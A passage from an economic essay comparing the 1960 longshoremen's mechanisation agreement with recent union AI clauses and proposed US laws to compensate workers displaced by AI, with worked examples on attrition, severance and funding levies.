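For example, if output grows by 2 per cent and 5 per cent of workers leave each year, productivity can grow by up to 7.4 per cent a year (1.02/0.95 = 1.074) before the employer has more workers than it needs. Shorter hours raise this limit. If hours per worker fall by a share *h* each year, the right-hand side becomes (1 − a) × (1 − h).

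According to Keesling, tonnage on the docks grew by an average of 6.3 per cent a year from 1960 to 1977, while tons per hour grew by 10.7 per cent. Hours therefore fell by about 4 per cent a year (1.063/1.107 = 0.960). The number of registered workers fell only about half as fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 16,428 ILWU longshoremen, clerks and foremen on the coast in 1958 and 11,401 in 1975, a fall of about 2 per cent a year.

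The two series cover slightly different years and groups, but they imply that the work available per registered man shrank by roughly a quarter. The men absorbed part of the loss by working shorter weeks, and from 1972 the Pay Guarantee Plan replaced some of their lost pay.

The averages hide a sharp change in about 1969.

| Average change per year | 1960–69 | 1969–77 | 1960–77 |
|---|---|---|---|
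| Tonnage | +8.0% | +4.5% | +6.3% |
| Tons per hour | +7.7% | +14.1% | +10.7% |
| Hours of work | +0.3% | −8.4% | −3.9% |

Until 1969 the promise could be kept without any men leaving. After that, 8.4 per cent of the men would have had to leave each year to keep the rest fully employed. Lim's figures for retirements and deaths in the early 1960s suggest that 5 or 6 per cent of A men were leaving each year, even with the fund paying them to go. That rate would have been enough to offset the average yearly fall in work over the whole period if nobody had replaced the men who left. But the union and employers recruited thousands of B men during the boom, so there were more men on the register when work fell sharply.

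### Three cases for AI

The table applies the test to an office of 1,000 people over two years, using assumed rates rather than forecasts. In two of the cases, productivity doubles in two years, growing 41.4 per cent a year. The fastest doubling of output per hour on the docks took five years, from 1969 to 1974.

| | Slow change | Doubling, low turnover | Doubling, high turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
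| Output growth per year | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Productivity growth per year | 10% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| Workers leaving per year | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Workers needed after two years | 877 | 551 | 551 |
| Workers remaining, with no hiring | 810 | 810 | 490 |
| **Result** | **67 vacancies** | **259 too many** | **61 vacancies** |

Attrition is too slow only in the low-turnover office, where 810 people remain and there is work for 551. That office's output would have to grow by 27 per cent a year to avoid a surplus of staff. This could happen if a much cheaper service attracted enough new customers.

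Otherwise the employer could share out the work by cutting a 40-hour week to about 27 hours. If each person costs $60,000 a year in pay and benefits, keeping all 810 on full pay would cost about $19,200 per person per year for hours not worked. Laying off 259 people with a year's pay each would cost $15.5 million, about the same as paying all 810 for their unworked hours that year.

If productivity stops rising after two years and the other rates stay the same, the surplus falls to 150 people after three years and 48 after four, and is gone by the fifth. If each worker who is surplus at the end of a year counts as a full year of idle pay, the promise costs about $37 million in total, or $37,000 for each of the original 1,000 workers. Over the same four years, the employer saves about $123 million in labour, before the cost of the AI system. It could therefore pay for the promise with 30 per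 cent of those savings.

If productivity instead doubles again in the next two years, the office needs only 304 people after four years but still has 656. More than half of them have nothing to do, and the surplus keeps growing.

The high-turnover office avoids layoffs because so many people quit, but fewer may quit if other employers are also hiring less. There is some evidence of this from France. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, and that fewer contracts were ending too. If the share of people leaving the high-turnover office fell from 30 to 15 per cent a year, it would have 171 people too many after two years instead of 61 vacancies.

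### Jobs and layoffs in late 2026

The US labour market as a whole shows no collapse in employment. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, but employers cut 6,000 jobs and about 178,000 people left the labour force. Over the year the labour force shrank by 1 million. People who have stopped looking for work do not count as unemployed, so the rate can be low even when hiring is weak.

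Announced layoffs also fell. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counted 692,510 job cuts announced from January to November, 41 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

By contrast, cuts that employers attributed to AI rose. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Challenger figures, puts them at 142,393 for the same 11 months. That was 21 per cent of all announced cuts and 160 per cent more than a year before. November had 20,992, over 16 times as many as October. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Challenger noted that consumer-goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI.

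A monthly figure that can rise sixteenfold probably depends on a few large announcements. These announcements are of planned cuts, some of which will take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Spread over about four years, that is 5 to 9 per cent a year, which the company might achieve largely through attrition.

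### Hiring of young workers

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment concerns people in their early twenties. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations with those in less exposed ones.

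Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other occupations (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the three economists found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

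Higher interest rates are one rival explanation, since they discourage companies from expanding. Brynjolfsson replied in Fortune (2026) that the industries most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, are among the least exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening well after rates peaked, and it remained when the economists excluded technology firms and accounted for remote work.

Other checks weakened the result. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the paper, acknowledges that the gap shrinks after accounting for education and that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in the economists' payroll sample than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

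Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data and compared it with earlier recessions. They measured how far employment in exposed industries had fallen behind employment in other industries for people aged 22 to 24, then subtracted the equivalent figure for people aged 35 to 44. By the end of 2025, the younger group had lost about 16 per cent relative to the older group. But the same calculation gives about 15 per cent for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and 18 per cent for the 2008–09 recession, both of which preceded generative AI.

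In the earlier episodes, employment in exposed industries fell for both age groups, whereas recently it may have risen slightly for the older group. This fits the idea that AI replaces beginners and helps experienced workers, but the rise was too small to be sure of.

Meng and Chen also used a household survey that ran to September 2026. They found a gap of about 12 per cent by occupation, which fell to an uncertain 2 per cent when they gave equal weight to each combination of occupation, state and month. The number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed since 2022 in that survey, but it had fallen behind because employment was growing elsewhere.

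If young people were struggling to enter these occupations, one might expect more unemployed graduates. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for work. This held in comparisons with previous summers and with older graduates and young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

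This is consistent with the payroll study, because a graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead is employed but missing from the count of young programmers. It also suggests that most graduates shut out of exposed jobs have found something else to do.

Studies of individual employers could settle more, because they can compare companies that adopted AI with those that did not, but their results so far conflict. Meng and Chen's review cites one US study in which companies that adopted AI hired fewer junior staff, and another in which companies using a coding assistant hired more entry-level software engineers. A Danish study found no fall in early-career employment that could be linked to adoption. In France, Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between companies that used AI heavily and other companies.

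The evidence that young people have fewer openings in exposed occupations is fairly good, but the evidence that AI is the main reason is weaker. A contract or law that pays people for jobs lost to AI would require deciding whether AI was the main reason in each claim, not just across the economy.

### Proving that AI caused a loss

Under the 1961 income guarantee, it was hard to separate the effect of machines from that of a fall in trade, even though the trustees could count the tons of cargo and hours of work in each port. Separating the effect of AI from a fall in business would probably be harder in offices, because few have a measure of output as simple as tons of cargo.

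Suppose an insurance company receives 10 per cent fewer claims than last year and uses 30 per cent fewer hours of clerks' time. Hours per claim have fallen by 22 per cent (0.70/0.90 = 0.78). Technology may have caused that fall, but the company may also have simplified its forms or sent the difficult claims to a contractor. The 10 per cent fall in claims may reflect a decline in trade, or customers may have moved to a cheaper competitor that uses AI for nearly everything. In the second case, AI caused the loss of work from fewer claims, even if the company had not adopted AI itself.

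Revelio Labs, a company that analyses workforce data, points out in its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) that employers may change their hiring plans before they introduce any AI tools. In such cases, a claimant required to show that a particular system took over the work could not do so.

Employers' explanations are a poor substitute. An employer can now blame AI for a layoff without penalty, and may prefer to do so if the real reason is weak sales. Fairlie and Wu cite the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has called AI a convenient scapegoat for layoffs, though he invests in AI and so has reasons to say this. If blaming AI meant having to compensate people, employers would have good reason to blame something else. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast want employers to name the work that AI will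 change. An arbitrator could check that description, but the employer would still write it.

### Triggers based on hours, headcount or output

A contract can avoid much of this argument by requiring payment when a chosen measure crosses a set limit, whatever the cause. Who gets paid depends on the measure. The table compares payments triggered by a fall in average hours per worker, a fall in the number of workers, and a rise in output per hour.

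| Situation | Average hours fall | Headcount falls | Output per hour rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession, employer shortens everyone's week | Pays | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| Recession, employer lays people off | Does not pay | Pays | Does not pay |
| AI raises productivity, employer shortens everyone's week | Pays | Does not pay | Pays |
| AI raises productivity, employer does not replace people who leave | Does not pay | Pays | Pays |
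| AI raises productivity and output grows just as fast | Does not pay | Does not pay | Pays |

Hours worked were a good measure of lost work on the docks because the hiring hall spread the work, so a shortage reduced everyone's hours. They would also work for freelancers and hourly staff if someone kept reliable records. Salaried employees usually work full time until they lose their jobs, so a limit on average hours could miss most of the harm.

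Headcount is easy to measure and would show when an employer had quietly stopped hiring. Employers could get around it by changing job titles or using contractors, so a contract would have to define headcount as everyone doing the work. The contract would also have to specify who gets the money. If a department shrinks from 100 people to 80 without a layoff, the remaining 80 may have lost nothing, and nobody knows who would have had the other 20 jobs.

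Tying payments to output per hour comes closest to the "share of the machine" that the longshoremen first wanted, because workers are paid even when growth means nobody loses a job. It works only where output is easy to define. A call centre can count calls, but if a chatbot takes the easy ones, the staff will be left with harder calls and handle fewer per hour, so their measured productivity will fall. The contract would have to include the chatbot's calls in the count.

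Combining two of these numbers can distinguish work lost to technology from work lost to a recession fairly well. For example, a contract could pay workers when total hours fall by more than 5 per cent while output holds steady or grows. Nobody would need to establish whether AI, new forms or better managers saved the hours. If an employer lost its customers to an AI-based competitor, its output would fall too and its workers would get nothing, so a combined trigger works best when it covers a whole industry.

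### Why age matters

Early retirement suited the longshoremen because the A men were 50 years old on average. The number of workers it can remove depends on how many are close to retiring. If a workforce is spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 65, lowering the retirement age from 65 to 62 gives a one-time reduction of about 7 per cent. The same change removes 12 per cent if the workforce is spread evenly between 40 and 65, and no one if nobody is over 45.

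Even a balanced workforce has too few older people for retirement to absorb a very fast change. In the low-turnover office, clearing the surplus of 259 through retirement alone would mean retiring nearly everyone over 50.

Those may also be the people the employer most wants to keep. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had grown among experienced workers in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice, and had fallen among young workers in jobs that depend on knowledge learned from books and written procedures. A longshoreman who retired left shifts that a younger man could work, but a senior employee's retirement may not create an opening for a beginner in an office where AI does the beginners' tasks.

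So far, the losses are concentrated among workers too young to benefit from retirement money. In Meng and Chen's household survey, the gap was about 12 per cent for workers aged 22 to 25, 8 per cent for those aged 26 to 29, and close to zero for those in their early thirties. A benefit like the longshoremen's, which took 25 years to earn in full, would pay nothing to a 24-year-old with two years' service. A guaranteed number of trainee places would help more, but it would limit how much the employer could shrink its workforce by not hiring.

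Existing workers may not press for such places if hiring fewer recruits makes their own jobs safer. Meng and Chen found that young workers had fallen further behind where union membership was above the median. They made this comparison after seeing their main results and say it cannot show that bargaining was the cause, but one would expect this pattern if unions were protecting their members through attrition.

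## What unions have obtained over AI so far

Most of the AI clauses that unions have won restrict how employers use the technology or give workers a say in it. Few pay anything to people who lose their jobs. There are five main types of clause: bans on replacing people with AI, requirements for notice and consultation, guarantees of retraining or another job, severance pay, and payments to workers when an employer uses AI in their place. Many contracts combine several. The ILA's limits on automated cranes are similar, but they concern port machinery.

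### Bans on replacing people

The union contract at Solid State Books, a bookseller in Washington, D.C., has one of the simplest AI clauses. It allows AI to enhance the work of union members but not to replace or displace human labour, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (2026). The three-year contract covers seven people at one shop. The national office of their union, the United Food and Commercial Workers, supplied the wording, so the same clause could easily appear in other contracts.

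The employer probably gave up little by agreeing to the ban, because a small bookshop has few jobs that AI could take over. In an office the ban would be worth more but harder to enforce. Suppose two of ten clerks resign and the other eight use AI to do all the work. The employer has dismissed nobody, so an arbitrator would have to decide whether AI had displaced two people or enhanced the work of eight. A fixed number of staff, like the longshoremen's gang sizes, would avoid that dispute.

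At ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, the union contract requires AI to support workers and not replace them. Managers must also notify the union and negotiate before they introduce new AI tools, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). A ban on replacement does not protect workers from layoffs that have other causes. In the Communications Workers' dispute with Microsoft over game workers' layoffs, it would have helped only if the union could show that AI had taken over the work.

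Film and television writers won narrower restrictions in 2023, after a long strike against the Hollywood studios. Under their contract, which ran until May 2026, AI could not be a writer and text it generated did not count as literary material. A studio could still give a writer an AI-generated draft to rewrite, but it had to disclose that AI had generated the draft and could not use it to reduce the writer's credit or pay. Studios also could not require writers to use AI.

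These terms protected the pay of the writers a studio hired, but not how many it hired. A separate part of the contract set a minimum staff of three to six writers for many television series, depending on the number of episodes, unless one person wrote every episode.

When a union wins a ban or a minimum crew size, it gains a work rule, and its members get no money for it. The longshoremen were paid in 1960 because they agreed to give up work rules they already had.

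### Notice and bargaining in newsrooms and hotels

The president of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, told Axios that the union had 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI terms. The best-known test of such terms was the 2025 arbitration at Politico. Politico's contract set conditions on notice, bargaining and oversight but did not require the union's permission to introduce AI tools, although Axios describes the company as having introduced them without permission. A company that met those conditions could probably introduce similar tools.

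Other journalists have learned of an AI tool only after their employer had used it. Phillips (2026), in *WHAT WE'RE READING*, quotes a report about the Tacoma News Tribune, where a reporter found a colleague's article republished in choppy prose without his byline. The paper's owner, McClatchy Media, had run the article through its "Content Scaling Agent", which rewrites stories for different lengths and audiences. The paper's union then made AI policy a central demand in its contract campaign.

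UNITE HERE, which represents hotel, casino and catering workers, began a national campaign for technology clauses in 2018. It thought that bargaining over one device at a time would leave it permanently behind, so it sought a procedure that would apply whenever an employer introduced something new during a contract. Harrison (2026), in *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win*, a sympathetic summary of the union's own report, lists the main terms:

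- up to six months' notice, with information about what the technology does
- negotiations before the employer uses it, whether it would replace jobs or only change them
- union representation for any new jobs it creates
- training at the employer's expense
- severance pay and a right of recall for people who lose their jobs.

Employers resisted, and the union's president at the time recalled that technology was the last issue settled both in Las Vegas, as the union prepared to strike, and in the 2018 strike against Marriott. Aramayo (2025) told the US Senate in *Written Statement of UNITE HERE* that the terms now covered over two-thirds of the union's members and had led to about a hundred agreements.

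Some of these agreements concern the quality of a job rather than its survival. Aramayo, who leads the union's local in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, described software that sets the order in which hotel housekeepers clean rooms. It made one housekeeper with 11 rooms on two floors switch floors four times and wings another three times, pushing a cart that can weigh several hundred pounds. The union has since negotiated agreements under which such programs can recommend an order but not dictate it.

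Casino workers have also won money through arbitration. In 2019 the Mandalay Bay casino in Las Vegas was introducing a drink-mixing machine called the Smartender. One server told The Nevada Independent that large orders could take 10 minutes, by which time her customers had often left without tipping (*In Vegas casino union dispute, balancing tech and a personal touch was key*). When casinos introduced such machines, servers documented the bartending work they still had to do. Harrison reports that they won the largest arbitration awards in the union's history, which made the machines unprofitable for the companies. The awards were for work that people were still doing, so they are not a precedent for compensating people who lose their jobs.

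Hotel workers in New York went further and ended the right their old contract gave hotels to introduce new technology unilaterally. According to the Hotel Trades Council's *Enhanced job security*, the contract that runs from July 2026 to June 2034 replaces that right with a requirement for 120 days' notice and bargaining before any change. In 2008, by contrast, the ILWU recognised employers' right to build robotic terminals.

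### Two Canadian disputes

Canadian unions have found it hard to win even a requirement that employers give notice of AI use. Ontario law bars hospital workers from striking, so an arbitration board sets their contract terms if talks fail. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union asked for notice whenever a hospital anticipated using AI, and a board refused on 17 August 2026. The decision covered 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

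The board reasoned that the existing article on technological change was already broad enough to cover AI. The union did not get its new clause, but it can use that reasoning the next time a hospital introduces an AI system and denies that the old article applies.

In the autumn of 2026, 6,100 staff at the University of Toronto came close to striking after the university announced that it would save $20 million by not replacing people who left. This method, attrition, had protected the longshoremen, but the Toronto staff objected to it because it could leave fewer people to do the work.

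*The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026) reports that the settlement included more job protections and a letter of intent on AI. The letter recognises a need to protect employees' data, have people review employment decisions, offer AI training and monitor AI's effect on administrative work. It does not outright protect anyone from being replaced.

Canadian employers have generally refused stronger terms, arguing that the technology is moving too fast and its effects are not yet known. This uncertainty can also help a union. Partnership on AI's *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers* describes how the FSU, a finance workers' union, used it to present early protections as good for both sides.

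### The task force at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, a not-for-profit US health insurer and hospital operator, agreed in August 2025 to consult its workers on AI much more broadly than most employers do. The agreement is with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 Kaiser nurses, technicians and other staff.

Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, followed the talks, in which 17 representatives from each side spent more than 150 hours on AI. The three researchers call the resulting agreement a landmark. Kochan had presented both sides with his own framework for involving workers before the talks, and both sides could comment on a draft of the report, so the researchers were not complete outsiders. But they describe the agreement's weaknesses in some detail.

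Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) creates a task force of five union and five management members. The task force discusses AI projects that affect two or more of Kaiser's regional markets, identifies training needs and makes recommendations. It can also discuss the use of AI in hiring, performance evaluation and discipline. Kaiser also has more than 3,500 "unit-based teams", in which staff and managers from one department meet to improve their work. These teams will get training in how to propose uses for new technology.

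Neither the task force nor the teams can stop a project. The agreement provides that "employee input will be incorporated" into decisions about technology, but does not specify how much weight that input will carry. Kaiser must tell the unions about new AI that monitors productivity or performance, and any dispute over this goes through the local contracts, not the national agreement. Kochan and colleagues conclude that the opening statement of values contains no clear, enforceable guardrails.

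The hardest argument was about timing. The unions wanted a say from the "inception" of a project, before Kaiser had defined the problem or chosen a product. Managers agreed that early advice could help but gave several reasons for not promising it:

- Decisions about technology often involve confidential information and specialist knowledge.
- Different parts of Kaiser buy their own systems, so no one could easily catch every project at the start.
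- Consultation might slow Kaiser down when it needed to stay competitive.
- "Inception" is hard to define, so the word could lead to many grievances.

Managers also said that a full inventory of the AI tools already in use might not be feasible. The unions replied that Kaiser had lost time in the past by buying systems before consulting staff. The final text offers "a forum for early engagement" without specifying how early. Kochan and colleagues noticed that few of the managers in the talks decided which technology to buy, so the task force's value will depend heavily on whether those who do join it.

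Kaiser had reasons to reach some agreement. Its managers seemed to accept that frontline staff would trust AI more if their union representatives could vouch for how Kaiser was using it. The promise also cost Kaiser little money, since it required meetings and training but not compensation.

During the wider contract talks, the Alliance's unions struck for five days in October 2025, and one of them struck for another four weeks early in 2026. The strikes were over pay and other economic terms, not AI. Kaiser ended national bargaining and settled with each local union on a pay rise of 21.5 per cent over four years, which it had first offered in October. The AI agreement remained as an addendum to the local contracts, of which there are 52 according to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026).

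### Retraining and another job

Job losses took up little of the AI talks at Kaiser because an older agreement already dealt with them. The Labor Management Partnership's *Employment and Income Security Agreement* (1999) commits Kaiser to "re-deploy, not lay-off" people whose jobs disappear. It works in stages:

1. Kaiser looks for a vacancy in the same kind of job, with similar hours, shifts and location and the same pay.
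2. If there is none, the worker moves to the most comparable job they qualify for and keeps their old rate of pay for a year, or longer if both sides agree.
3. During that time the worker has preference, where possible, for vacancies in their old job. If the old job is unlikely to return, they must look for retraining, which Kaiser intends to provide.
4. After the year, they receive the normal pay for the new job, unless the union and Kaiser have agreed on something else.

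For example, a full-time worker who moves from a job at $40 an hour to one at $32 would receive an extra $8 an hour for a year, or $16,640 in all. After that, they would still have a job but would earn $8 an hour less than they did before the move.

This pact, which has no expiry date, is the closest of these agreements to the trade the longshoremen made. In return for job security, the unions were expected to be flexible about contract rules on seniority and job posting, so that displaced workers could move into vacancies. Kaiser also expected to gain from the workers' cooperation. Its head at the time, David Lawrence, said employees could now take part in "streamlining and restructuring efforts" without fearing that they or a colleague would lose their job, according to the Los Angeles Times' *HMO to Provide Far-Reaching Job Protections*.

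The Kaiser agreement has an exception that could matter a great deal for AI. In "extraordinary circumstances", the usual terms do not automatically apply, and the two sides hold a high-level review to decide what is appropriate. Examples include technological changes that affect whole job classifications, and Kaiser's leaders decide whether a situation qualifies. The agreement therefore protects workers least if AI eliminates most of one occupation at once, when redeployment would also be most difficult.

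Job cuts have already tested the agreement, though nothing suggests that AI caused them. Kaiser gave SEIU-UHW, a union outside the Alliance, 60 days' notice that it intended to eliminate 231 positions in Northern California. Many were in admissions and member services, the kind of office work that AI could reduce. SEIU-UHW's *Download The complete EISA agreement* told members that the union would use the 60 days to seek alternatives, such as better early retirement terms. Anyone still affected would then have at least a year of protected employment and income. The union said it had kept groups of that size and larger from being forced out in the past.

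### Severance in the Las Vegas casinos

The Culinary Union, UNITE HERE's local in Las Vegas, has negotiated a set amount of compensation for jobs lost to technology. In November 2023 it reached five-year contracts with MGM Resorts, Caesars and Wynn. These cover 20,000, 10,000 and 5,000 workers respectively, according to Bloomberg Government's *MGM Workers in Las Vegas Ratify Deal Boosting Pay, Job Rights* (2023).

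Ted Pappageorge, the Culinary union's secretary-treasurer, described the terms in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *MGM workers cast 99 percent of votes for Culinary union contract*. Employers must give six months' notice of new technology and offer training to the workers it affects. If they lay off a worker because of the technology, they must pay $2,000 for each year of service and continue the worker's health and pension benefits for six months.

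Like the longshoremen's 1961 income guarantee, the payment applies only when technology is the cause. The notice makes this easier to prove because it records what the employer introduced and when. Pappageorge also said in the Culinary Union's *As VP meets with Las Vegas hospitality workers, there's still work to do* that the protection applies if an AI system has no effect at first but eliminates jobs later. This is important for software that improves after installation, but a longer delay means an employer can offer more alternative explanations for the job losses.

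Pappageorge told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that by 2026 the union was using its technology clauses "multiple times every month" (*Las Vegas hospitality braces for AI, but automation leads the way*). The clauses also cover notice and training, so this doesn't show how many people have received severance.

The severance does not rise with the employer's savings. Suppose a casino lays off 50 workers who average ten years' service and each cost $60,000 a year in pay and benefits. It makes a one-time severance payment of $1 million and saves $3 million every year, before the cost of the technology. The formula also makes new recruits the cheapest to lay off, and an employer that shrinks its staff by attrition pays nothing.

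These features help explain why the companies could accept the clause. They agreed under threat of a strike, but the clause costs them money only if they lay people off, and they can still adopt new technology after giving notice and holding talks. MGM had announced in 2019 that it was investing in technology to "reduce costs" and "maximize profitability", and severance on this scale would not have prevented that investment.

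### Payment for actors' digital replicas

The contract that film and television actors won in 2023, which ran until June 2026, tied payment to the use of digital replicas, or computer-generated copies of a particular performer. Producers needed the actor's consent. If a producer made a replica with the actor's participation and then used it in scenes the actor would otherwise have performed, the producer had to pay the actor for the days of work the replica replaced.

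If a replica replaced three days' work by an actor paid $1,500 a day, for instance, the producer would still owe the actor $4,500. The producer might save on travel and crew, but not on the actor's pay.

The contract gave actors less protection against synthetic performers that did not resemble anyone in particular. A producer that used one in place of a human actor had to notify the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, and bargain over compensation, but the contract guaranteed no amount. As AI-generated characters become more convincing, producers have more reason to use them instead of paying for replicas of real actors.

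Replica payments resemble the container royalties that New York employers began paying in 1960, because both rise with use and neither is a share of profits or savings. The replica money goes only to the actor the producer copies, not to the make-up artists or camera operators who would have worked on the same days.

### How the terms compare with 1960

The table compares the 1960 agreement with one example of each type of clause. For Kaiser, it combines the AI agreement with the older job-security agreement.

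| | What workers gave up | What displaced workers get | Compensation fund | What makes payments rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longshoremen, 1960 | Limits on loads, gang sizes and handling | No layoffs for A men, an income guarantee and retirement money | $29 million | Nothing, until the contract is renewed |
| Solid State Books | No known work rule | No payment, but a ban on displacement | None | Not applicable |
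| Politico | No known work rule | No payment specific to AI, but notice and bargaining | None | Not applicable |
| Kaiser Permanente | Some flexibility on seniority and job posting | Another job, with the old pay for at least a year | None, though there is a joint training fund | More people moved to lower-paid jobs |
| Las Vegas casinos | No known work rule | $2,000 per year of service and six months' benefits | None | More layoffs, or longer service |
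| Film and television actors, 2023 | Consent to a replica, one actor at a time | Pay for the days a replica replaces | None | More use of replicas |

No AI contract yet pays displaced workers on the scale of the 1960 agreement. The longshoremen's fund came to roughly $2,000 for each man it covered, or about $20,000 in 2023 prices, and employers owed the money whether or not anyone lost work. If one in 20 workers under the five-year Las Vegas contract lost a job to technology, and those workers had ten years' service on average, severance would come to $1,000 for each worker covered, a twentieth of the 1960 figure in 2023 prices.

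The gap is smaller for an individual worker with long service. A longshoreman who retired in 1961 with 25 years' service received $7,920, about $80,000 in 2023 prices. A casino worker with the same service would get $50,000. A casino worker laid off at 35 after ten years would get $20,000. A longshoreman of that age had no claim on the retirement money unless he became disabled or died, but he kept his place on the register, whereas the casino worker would have to find another job.

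## Compensation where there is no union to bargain

The Las Vegas casinos promised severance for jobs lost to technology because a union could threaten to strike. Most programmers, clerks and call-centre workers have no union to negotiate such a promise, but a law could still require someone to compensate them. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes recent bills in the US Congress. Many would pay for training, and some would also pay cash.

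### Who pays

The longshoremen's employers paid into the 1960 fund mostly by the ton of cargo, so a company paid the same whether it used machines or men. A government could instead finance a public fund by taxing payrolls, AI use or profits.

Suppose two insurers each handle a million claims a year, and a fund has to raise $2 million from them. The first has a payroll of $60 million, spends $2 million on AI and makes a profit of $10 million. The second uses AI for most of the work. It has a payroll of $20 million, spends $18 million on AI and makes a profit of $30 million.

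| Levy | Rate | First insurer pays | AI-based insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 2.5 per cent | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| AI spending | 10 per cent | $0.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Profits | 5 per cent | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Claims handled | $1 a claim | $1 million | $1 million |

A payroll levy is easy to collect, but companies that keep their staff pay the most. A levy on AI spending charges more to companies that replace staff with AI, but it also taxes uses that replace nobody, such as checking X-rays for missed tumours. A levy on profits has less effect on whether a company chooses people or software, but it raises nothing from a company that is losing money.

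Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bill in September 2026 that would tax the largest technology companies to finance an AI Horizon Fund. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), the taxes would apply to their digital advertising revenue, AI use and "excess profits" from AI. The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. Among other things, the bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 per cent of a worker's former pay for 26 weeks.

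Kelly's office gave Roll Call no estimate of what the taxes would raise. Someone who had earned $1,200 a week would receive $900 a week, or $23,400 over the 26 weeks. If the fund paid the whole benefit and spent money on nothing else, its first $30 billion would cover about 1.3 million such people. It would cover more if states kept paying their present share.

In *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly's collection of endorsements of the bill, the technologist Jason Goldman praises it because it would tax the industry, "so the cost doesn't fall on workers alone". But AI companies could pass some of the tax on to their customers, including employers that use AI without dismissing anyone.

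The usual objection to taxing AI use is that it would slow down a useful technology, and how much it would do so depends partly on the form of the tax. A House bill from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would tax certain large AI models and spend the money on creating jobs. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) lists housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care among the uses. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes. If a fixed charge per token added 5 per cent to the price today and the price then fell by 90 per cent, the same charge would add 50 per cent, a problem that a percentage tax would avoid.

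Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to avoid taxing AI use. His Senate bill, the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), would end "bonus depreciation" for AI data centres for five years. This tax break lets a company deduct the cost of new equipment immediately instead of over several years. The Treasury would transfer the extra revenue to a fund for workers.

Losing the tax break mostly changes when companies pay. Suppose they buy $100 billion of equipment every year, pay tax at 21 per cent, and would otherwise spread each deduction evenly over five years. In the first year they could deduct only $20 billion instead of $100 billion, so the fund would receive $16.8 billion. In the second year they could deduct another $20 billion for the first year's equipment, so the fund would receive $12.6 billion. The amount would fall to $8.4 billion, then $4.2 billion, then nothing.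 Faster growth in investment would make the payments last longer, but the fund could still run low just as more people needed help. But a delayed deduction is unlikely to discourage investment as much as a new tax of the same size would.

### Who qualifies

Proving that AI caused a worker's loss is difficult, so Warner's bill would not require workers to show that AI was the "sole or primary cause". The Labor Department would give priority to groups it identified from unemployment claims, wage records, hiring trends and similar data. These groups include people whose hours or pay have fallen substantially, and recent graduates and beginners facing weaker hiring.

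They would mainly get training, with possible help towards housing, child care or transport. Cash is less certain, since wage insurance and extra unemployment benefits appear only among the possible pilot projects. Under one of the grants, for students and people already in work, participants would pay a third of a course's cost at the start and another third if they dropped out.

An older federal programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), helps people who lose their jobs because of international trade. It does require a finding about cause, but for a group of workers rather than for each one. Once the Labor Department certifies a layoff, the workers involved can claim without each proving why they lost their job. The same method could work for a call centre that closes after its owner installs a chatbot. It would not cover graduates the call centre would otherwise have hired, because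 they were never part of the layoff.

### When payments start

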